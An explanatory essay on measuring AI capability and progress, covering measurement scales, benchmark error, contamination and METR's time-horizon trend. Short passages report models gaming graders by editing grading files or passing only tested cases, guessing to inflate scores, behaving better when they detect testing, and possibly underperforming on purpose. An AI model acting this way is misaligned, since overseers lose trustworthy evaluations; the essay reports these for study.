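# Can AI capability be measured, and can its rate of progress be known?

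## What would we need to know in order to say how fast AI is improving?

Measuring AI capability means trying to put numbers on what AI systems can do. Most of the systems being measured are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. People use them to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies release new models many times a year, and after each release people claim that progress is exponential, has sped up or has hit a wall.

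For years, claims about how fast AI was improving rested on test scores. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 New York Times article published in The Star, recounts how companies ran their models through exams and compared the results. More recently, a single chart has drawn more attention than any exam. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, plots the length of task that AI models can complete, and the line climbs steeply. Optimists take the line as a sign that machines will soon match skilled people at most work, people who worry about AI safety take it as a warning of catastrophe, and one widely read critic thinks the method behind it is close to useless. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what the vertical axis means. We can't conclude much from a rising number until we know what one more unit of it represents.

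### From a score to an ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI models. The tester gives the model each task and applies the rule to its output. The tester may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a key, or run the model's code for a programming task to see whether it passes a set of checks. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right.

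A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Testers then move on to a harder one, so any long history of AI progress draws on many tests, each covering a limited range of difficulty. Claims about the pace of AI usually concern frontier models, meaning those that outperformed all earlier models when they were released. Since late 2024, many of these have been reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering.

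Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of programming tasks, and someone concludes that it is a fairly good software engineer. That conclusion rests on two assumptions. The first is that the score reflects the skill the tasks call for, which may be wrong if the model saw the answers in its training data or failed to follow the required format. The second is that a model with this skill also has the ability people care about. A software engineer also decides what is worth building and finds out what the customer meant, and short, well-specified tasks may require neither.

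Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability in its name. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a language model's capability as a "construct", a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly the way height can, so testers have to look for indirect signs. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, then models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity), and scores on these benchmarks should agree more closely with each other than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to fifty-six benchmarks, including tests of safety.

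Passing these checks is good evidence but not proof, since several tests can share the same flaw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the psychologist Denny Borsboom also requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in the results, which is much harder to show than a correlation. Even a test that met this standard might not show how much better one model is than another.

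### Three kinds of scale

In the 1930s, a British committee of nineteen scientists spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, and its members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. To resolve the dispute, Stevens (1946) argued in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far the numbers can be relabeled without losing information. Three of these kinds matter here.

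Positions in a race form an ordinal scale. They show the order in which the runners finished, but not the gaps between them. The winner may have beaten the runner-up by a fraction of a second and the third runner by a minute. Labelling the positions 1, 10 and 500 instead of 1, 2 and 3 would convey the same information. This relabelling is an order-preserving transformation, which keeps the ranking but may change the gaps between the numbers.

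Celsius is an interval scale, which means that equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as the rise from 20 to 30. In Fahrenheit these temperatures are 50, 68 and 86, and the two rises are still equal, at 18 degrees each. But Celsius has no meaningful zero, so ratios of Celsius temperatures mean nothing. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of a day at 90°F after a day at 45°F. The second day looks twice as warm in Fahrenheit, but in Celsius the temperatures are 7.2 and 32.2 degrees, which makes it look more than four times as warm.

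The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, which makes it a ratio scale. A ratio scale is an interval scale with a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. Those two days were about 280 and 305 kelvins, so the second was roughly 9% hotter.

Different claims about AI require different measurement scales. "This model is better than that one" requires only an ordinal scale. "AI improved faster this year than last" compares the size of two gaps, so it requires an interval scale, as does any claim of acceleration or slowdown. "Ten times better" requires a ratio scale, and so does "exponential" in its ordinary sense of a quantity that doubles at a steady rate. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles at every step, but an interval scale permits adding ten to each number, and the resulting series, 11, 12, 14, 18, does not double. On an interval scale,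 one could still report that each gain was twice the last, but not that capability itself had doubled.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) classifies AI measures by type of scale. A leaderboard of models is ordinal. Training time, energy use and the number of a model's internal parameters are on ratio scales, but they describe how developers build and run a model and don't measure its ability. Perrier's only example of an interval scale is a "hypothetical" capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of results.

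### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory releases one model a year for three years, and the models score 20%, 40% and 60% on the same benchmark. Has progress been steady?

| | Tasks right | Log-odds | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20% | −1.39 | 0.25 |
| Year 2 | 40% | −0.41 | 0.67 |
| Year 3 | 60% | 0.41 | 1.50 |
| Gain from year 1 to year 2 | 20 points | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Gain from year 2 to year 3 | 20 points | 0.81 | 0.83 |

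Suppose the top AI score on a test rises from 20% to 40% in one year and to 60% in the next. In percentage points, progress is steady, at twenty points each year. The result changes if we use odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one. A score of 20% is 20 right answers to 80 wrong, or odds of 0.25. The odds then rise to about 0.67 and 1.5, so the second gain is twice the first and progress is accelerating. If we take the natural logarithm of the odds, the second gain is smaller than the first, about 0.81 compared with 0.98, so progress is slowing down.

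Each column has a sensible use. Percentage points suit someone who wants to know how many more tasks of this kind the model can take over. Odds suit someone who has to repair every failure by hand and wants to know how many tasks succeed for each one that fails. Statisticians who analyse exams usually use log-odds. Every column ranks the three models in the same order, because each is an order-preserving transformation of the others, but the columns show different rates of improvement.

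A little calculus shows why this happens. Write *c* for a model's true capability, supposing there is such a quantity, and *s* = *f*(*c*) for its score, where all we know about *f* is that it rises as *c* rises. Over time the score changes at the rate

*s*′ = *f*′(*c*) · *c*′

and its acceleration is

*s*″ = *f*′(*c*) · *c*″ + *f*″(*c*) · (*c*′)²

Since *f*′ is positive, the score goes up whenever capability does, so we can tell the direction of progress from the score. The score's acceleration has an extra term that depends on *f*″, the curvature of the link between capability and score. If the link is a straight line, *f*″ is zero and an acceleration in the score reflects an acceleration in capability. If the link bends, the score can accelerate while capability grows steadily or even slows. We therefore can't tell from the graph whether AI is speeding up unless we already know the curvature.

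The same problem appears in real data on schoolchildren. In two large American surveys, the gap in reading scores between black and white children seemed to grow from kindergarten to third grade. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, rescaled the scores in ways that they considered plausible and that kept every child's rank the same. On the new scales, the gap shrank over the same years in one survey, and most of its growth disappeared in the other.

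### Why scores can rank models but not size the gaps

Even a mediocre test can be good enough to rank people. A pupil who spells 18 words out of 20 correctly is probably a better speller than one who spells 12. This inference requires only that scores tend to rise with ability. Concluding that the first pupil is one and a half times as good a speller would require something close to a law relating the score to the skill, and another relating the skill to whatever "good at spelling" means outside the test. Such laws exist for some abilities. A typist who does 80 words a minute is twice as fast as one who does 40, because typing speed is itself a rate. Nobody has found such a law for reasoning, programming or research.

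Benchmark scores are hard to interpret near the ends of the scale. A model that scores zero on research-level mathematics may still do school algebra well, and a perfect score does not show complete mastery. Gains must also shrink as scores approach the maximum, so a flattening curve on a nearly saturated benchmark is not evidence that AI progress has stalled.

In between, the gaps in score depend on which tasks the designer included. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an online essay, points out that a ten-point gain early on may reflect a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gain later, because a designer can pack a benchmark with tasks of similar difficulty. If a benchmark has ten tasks at the easiest level, ten at the next, sixty at the third and twenty at the hardest, models that climb one level a year will score 10%, 20%, 80% and 100%. The score jumps 60 points in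 the third year only because the designer wrote sixty tasks at that level. Spreading the tasks evenly would fix this only if the designer knew which steps in difficulty are equal, which is the original question.

The value of a one-point gain in score also depends on the use. Software that calculates drug doses may be unusable below 99.9% accuracy, so that the step from 99% to 99.9% is the only one that matters. Software that proposes new drugs to try might transform the field with a hit rate of 2%, and any further improvement would be a bonus.

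As Perrier notes, there may be no single scale that ranks models from worse to better, because one model may write better code while another reasons better about law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two philosophers of science, Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt, who argue that poverty and social exclusion have too many sides for any one metric and call for a set of separate indices. AI capability could well need separate indices too.

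One reply to these objections is to define capability as whatever the benchmark measures. This removes the gap between score and ability by definition, but it also narrows the claim from "AI is accelerating" to "scores on this test are accelerating", which few people outside the field would care about. A better reply is that a rough interval scale can be good enough for some purposes. Stevens himself conceded that psychologists often get fruitful results by treating ordinal scores as if their intervals were equal, and that the error is only as large as the inequality of the intervals. This reply helps least with acceleration, because a modest distortion of the scale is enough to change whether progress appears to be speeding up.

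Psychologists also disagree about whether statistics can show that an attribute has equal units. Joel Michell accuses his colleagues of assuming that it does without ever seriously testing the assumption. Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh answer that researchers do test it, indirectly, when they use item response models. They suppose that the attribute is a quantity, work out what pattern of right and wrong answers would follow, and check that pattern against the data.

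People can also judge some gaps without a scale. The skill gap between a chess beginner and a grandmaster is clearly larger than the gap between two grandmasters. If AI progress had sped up or slowed down that dramatically, observers could tell without a benchmark. Most of the disputed claims are about smaller changes, such as a doubling of speed or a bend in a trend line. As alternatives to the trend line, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests tracking specific milestones, comparing the outputs of older and newer models, or looking at data on use and economic value.

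### What the history of the thermometer offers

Temperature was once in a similar state. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) retells the story from *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang. In 1776 the Royal Society in London appointed a committee to standardize thermometers, the best of which differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Air pressure explained part of the difference, but dissolved air also affected boiling. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove its dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. The boiling point became a usable standard only after experimenters learned to control the conditions and to put the thermometer in the steam rather than the water.

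Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can still disagree between them. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on Chang's book, gives readings for thermometers that all show 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer shows 25, 50 and 75, the alcohol one shows 22, 44 and 70, and one filled with water shows 5, 26 and 57. So an object that warms steadily by the mercury thermometer warms faster and faster by the water one, in steps of 5, 21, 31 and 43 degrees. The example of the three models has the same problem. Nobody could check directly which liquid was right, because finding out how a liquid expands with temperature requires already having a way to measure temperature.

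In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, without trying to prove that any of them was correct. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers with air of different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of one another. Air was therefore the better choice, though still not proven correct. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute scale from the theory of heat engines, revised it in light of James Joule's work on energy, and worked with Joule to connect it to actual gas thermometers. Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build better theory, and then use the theory to correct the standard.

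AI research could develop the same way, and in some respects more easily, because researchers can run a model on the same task a thousand times without tiring it, or remove parts of it to see what changes. Some have started to look for fixed points. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes anchoring AI scales to human reference levels, much as Celsius anchored his to water, and discusses the objection that how difficult a task is for people may have little to do with how difficult it is for an AI. For example, multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is hard for almost anyone but trivial for a computer.

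Other differences make AI harder to measure than temperature. Before there were thermometers, people already agreed fairly well about what was hotter than what, whereas informed people now disagree about whether today's models are close to human ability or far from it. Readings from the common thermometer liquids differed by moderate amounts, but measures of AI progress differ in shape, with some rising in nearly a straight line over the same years in which others bend sharply upward. Benchmark designers also choose new tasks that current models can almost do, since a test that every model passes or fails is useless for comparing them, so the tests change as the models improve. Boiling water stayed the same for the seventy-one years between the Royal Society's committee and Regnault's published tables of 1847, while the AI models that anyone would want to calibrate against are out of date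 within months.

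## How far can a single benchmark score be trusted?

A benchmark score can be wrong even if the scale is perfect. It depends on the model's ability, but also on which questions the designer chose, whether the answer key is right, what the model saw in training and how the tester ran the benchmark. Some of the resulting errors average out over many questions, but those that push most scores in the same direction or grow as models improve can distort a trend line.

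### Chance

The questions in a benchmark are a sample. The designer could have written thousands of others of the same kind, and a model that scores 50% on this set would score a little more or less on another. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model gets half of 400 questions right, the standard error of its score is 2.5 percentage points. Scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the model's true success rate on questions of this kind is probably between 45% and 55%.

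The difference between two such scores is noisier than either score alone, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a gap of less than seven points could be luck. Detecting acceleration takes three scores, because it means comparing one gain with the next, and the difference between the gains has a standard error of about 6.1 points. If a model gained 10 points one year and its successor gained 20 the next, the results on a benchmark of this size would still be consistent with steady progress. These standard errors are somewhat too large when all the models answer the same questions, because part of the luck then cancels out.

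Many current benchmarks are much smaller. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of an independent testing firm, lists 66 tasks for one programming benchmark and 40 for a set of hard science problems. At a score of 50%, their standard errors are about 6 and 8 percentage points. The firm gives each model several tries at every question in these sets, which averages out the model's inconsistency but not the chance variation from the choice of questions.

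Some leaderboards show the uncertainty in their scores. On its *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* leaderboard (2025), Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, ranked seven models with scores from 6.58% to 8.61% joint fourth because their margins of error overlapped. But *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

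The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Cartography*, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. After accounting for the models' ability, they found that success on some questions was still correlated with success on others. Such questions partly overlap, so 400 of them provide less information than 400 independent ones, and the true error is larger than the formula gives.

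### Faulty questions

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020, was for years the usual test for language models. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. GPT-4.1 was therefore within about three points of the practical maximum, although its score seemed to leave almost ten points for improvement.

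Harder tests are harder to check. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in early 2025. *HLE-Verified* (2026) could confirm 668 of the questions as they stood and marked another 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on its revised version of the exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong.

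Programming benchmarks can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a real bug or missing feature and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. One set of tests called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Another task described only one of the three bugs whose fixes its tests checked.

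That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 are all sound. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has put the share at only 5% to 10%. If OpenAI is right, the practical maximum score was around 84%, and the slow rise in the best score from 74.9% to 80.9% over the six months before the audit is weak evidence of whether models were still improving.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After auditing that benchmark too, OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdraws the recommendation. By that estimate, a model that passes 80% of the tasks must be passing some of the broken ones. This is possible because, while some faulty tests reject correct code, others check so little that an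 incomplete fix passes. A model can also pass an unfair test if it already knows the answer.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its problems and their human-written fixes are public, and many AI developers train on the projects they come from. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

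OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark, with up to fifteen turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the fix for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini could repeat details of the description and the fix word for word. This is strong evidence of exposure, but the published examples are the clearest ones, and they can't be used to estimate how much exposure raised the scores. Exposure also makes progress harder to measure because it can grow over time. Newer models train on newer copies of the web, which contain more benchmark material, so scores could rise even if ability didn't.

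Testers have responded by keeping questions secret. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to held-out questions in the September version of its combined index, and reports that the October version draws 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers. But secrecy also makes a test's faults harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench because they could read the tasks, which outsiders can't do with a private test.

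### Who ran the test, and how

AI companies usually test their own models and choose which results to publish. Suppose a company tries ten equally good versions of a model on a 400-question benchmark and reports the highest score. On average, that score will be almost four points above the model's true level through luck alone.

Companies can also differ in which questions they count. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 3.7's on 489. Companies usually leave tasks out because they don't run reliably on their computers, and Epoch AI, which leaves out 16, expects the effect to be negligible. Still, a score of 75% on 477 tasks could correspond to anything from about 71.5% to 76% on the full set, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23, and that range is wide enough to change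 the ranking of models with similar scores.

Elicitation covers the tools, prompts, attempts and computing budget a tester gives a model to bring out its best performance. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE with tools. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis had measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% without tools on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam. The models, questions and access to tools all differ, so we can't tell from the six-point gap how much better the newer model is.

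Differences of this kind also show up in public rankings. Hardy and colleagues found that who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation relevant to its rank, more than the model's architecture did. That figure combines differences in training, documentation and submission habits, so it isn't an estimate of cheating. It does mean that some apparent differences between types of model are actually differences between the people who submit them.

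### Models that play to the test

Developers train many models by rewarding output that an automatic grader accepts, but the grader may accept output that nobody wanted. A programming model might write code that handles only the tested cases, or change the grading files if it can reach them. Loose tests make the first shortcut possible. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro for OpenAI judged loose tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of its tasks, while an AI-assisted review of the same tasks put the figure at 4.1%.

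Guessing is a milder way to inflate a score. Most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Artificial Analysis tries to correct for this in AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions, by scoring accuracy separately from how well a model avoids false answers. In the firm's tests of October and November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%. On a test that counts only right answers, Astra would gain some points by guessing more often.

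According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems also typically recognise when they are being tested, and they behave better when they do. This mostly undermines tests of behaviour, such as whether a model would take dangerous actions when nobody is checking. For tests of ability, METR is concerned that a capable model could deliberately underperform, which would make its score an underestimate. METR has improved its automated monitors for catching cheating and deliberate underperformance. It is also considering more realistic simulations, but doesn't know whether they are feasible.

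### Passing the test and doing the job

A score with none of these errors could still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine how benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 define and test the abilities they are named after. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Most papers defined the ability, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

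Benchmarks that borrow questions can inherit hidden limits. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it would handle larger ones. The review's exact percentages deserve some caution, because pairs of experts who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also doesn't cover the newest benchmarks, some of which are more realistic.

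METR tested directly how well a benchmark score reflects real software work. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), it recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a software project accepts) from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how much reviewers' judgments vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

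Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests. The models' approval rates were on average 24 points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the models. They had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after criticism. METR also expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. But the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different now.

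METR also looked for tasks where the benchmark's tests had failed a patch that a maintainer would accept, and found only one in 27. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that most of the hard tasks it audited were faulty. But METR's sample was small, and a patch that fails an unfair test may have other flaws that a maintainer would object to.

The size of the gap matters less for measuring the pace of progress than whether the gap is changing. If maintainers always accepted half of the patches that pass the tests, the number of acceptable patches would still double whenever the benchmark score did. METR found that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to be evidence either way. There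 is therefore good evidence that SWE-bench overstated how useful these models were, but only weak evidence that it overstated how fast they were improving.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to close the gap. FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis added to its index in October 2026, grades a patch on whether a maintainer would merge it. An AI judge applies much of that standard, so its judgments also need to be checked.

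### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Suppose a model completes a task only if it gets all ten steps right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰. Suppose also that *p* rises by ten percentage points with each new model.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
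| 50% | 0.1% | |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| 70% | 2.8% | 2.2 points |
| 80% | 10.7% | 7.9 points |
| 90% | 34.9% | 24.1 points |
| 100% | 100% | 65.1 points |

On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the first two models would probably score zero. Observers would see no ability, then a few successes and then a leap, even though accuracy on each step rose by the same amount from one model to the next. A benchmark that gave partial credit for each correct step would show a straight line. All-or-nothing scoring is still reasonable, because a customer who needs the whole task done does go from getting nothing to getting nearly everything. But that leap in usefulness doesn't show that the models suddenly began to learn faster. This arithmetic also may not hold for real models, which can, for instance, go back and correct an error at step four.

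This idea changed how researchers thought about "emergent abilities", skills that seem to be absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) looked at arithmetic problems on which OpenAI's GPT-3 models had seemed to improve suddenly. The jump appeared when only a completely correct answer counted. When the researchers instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, digit by digit, the same outputs improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

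Later work has shown that this doesn't explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text after their first stage of training. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, then improved, even under smoother scoring rules. A sudden rise in a score is therefore a reason to rescore the same answers with partial credit. If the jump disappears, the scoring rule produced it, but if it remains, something in the models or the tasks may have changed.

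### Right once and right every time

The same multiplication affects easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of the eighteen models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants.

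Some of that fall is unavoidable. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors falling at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower figure therefore isn't necessarily evidence of a separate weakness, but it is more relevant to anyone who wants to let a model work unsupervised. The choice of rule matters a great deal for weaker models. The least consistent one scored 18.6% under the strict rule, about 80 points lower than when one success in four tries was enough.

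Kelly and colleagues deliberately collected questions that AI models sometimes get wrong, so these percentages do not describe easy questions in general. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved seeing rather than reasoning. Giving the models more time to think helped much less with these errors than it did with text.

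### What a score does establish

Humanity's Last Exam shows how quickly a hard test can become easier for models. When Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8% on the full set, and they thought 50% was plausible by the end of that year. Lee reported a best score of 44.7% in April 2026 and guessed that models might begin to saturate the exam in a year or two. Seven months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%.

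The starting score was low partly because the exam's makers had screened out questions that the models of the time could answer. It also depends on which questions are counted. Lee starts from 13.4%, the best result on the text-only questions, which means scores have risen by a factor of five and a half rather than nine. Tools also account for part of the rise. But chance, faulty questions and a change of subset can't come close to explaining a gain of sixty points. Contamination could in principle explain it, though models have also improved greatly on private tests. The newer models are clearly much better at this kind of question, even if nobody can say how many times better.

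A small difference between two models' scores can be trusted when the same tester gave both models the same questions, tools and number of attempts, and the difference is well beyond the margin of error. Even then, it holds only for that scoring method. In METR's study, 61 of GPT-5's patches and 60 of Claude Opus 4's passed the automated tests, but the maintainers found the quality of GPT-5's code substantially worse.

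## What does METR's time horizon measure, and how well?

Benchmarks saturate and are replaced by harder ones, so percentage scores can't provide a long record of progress. METR tries to solve this with the time horizon, which replaces the percentage with an amount of human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and used it to put GPT-2, from 2019, on the same chart as the models of 2025.

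The horizon describes how hard a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an AI system can work by itself. The AI usually finishes several times faster than the person. METR says on its running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. It has in mind work that is harder to divide, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

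### From tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. HCAST supplied 97 longer tasks, which take from one minute to 30 hours. For example, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person about nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight hours. The other seven tasks, from RE-Bench, are eight-hour machine-learning research problems.

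METR then paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks while being timed. They had about five years of experience on average, and made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. METR had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

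Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, using a scaffold (software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it). An automatic scorer marked each run as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a graded score, METR set the pass mark at human level. For example, a model passes a RE-Bench task if it at least matches the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

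The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half when *x* is zero. The fitted values of *h* and β are those that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. When a task is exactly as long as *h*, the input to σ is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

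Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length.

| Task length for a person | Doublings from 4 hours | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 shorter | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 shorter | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 longer | 35% |
| 16 hours | 2 longer | 23% |

A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than a four-hour task, so the predicted success rate is σ(0.6 × 2), or 77%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 0.8. At that length, the expression inside σ equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and dividing this by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings. Four hours halved 2.3 times is about 48 minutes. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is little more than one minute.

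The curve averages over tasks that can differ a great deal. METR's page, for example, puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A doubling every seven months

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. On that line, the horizon doubles every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They noted that o3 lay above the line, so the trend might have sped up since 2024. If the long-run trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

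The slope of this line is more trustworthy than any single horizon. If METR's professionals had all taken twice as long as they should have, every task length and horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time wouldn't change, because multiplying all the horizons by two only moves the line up. The choice of tasks has a similar effect. If the four-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, all the models that can attempt them get higher horizons.

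*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far this protection extends by carrying the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

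An error that grows with task length can still change the slope. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks are timed correctly, but its eight-hour tasks would really take four hours. A model series that seems to have doubled three times, from one hour to eight, has then doubled only twice, from one hour to four, and the true doubling time is 50% longer. Over the whole period since GPT-2, the same error would remove only one doubling out of about twelve. Mistakes in timing the longest tasks therefore have fairly little effect on the long-run trend, but they can substantially change the trend over the latest year or two. A later METR note on the paper's limitations, written by one of the paper's main authors, includes this concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

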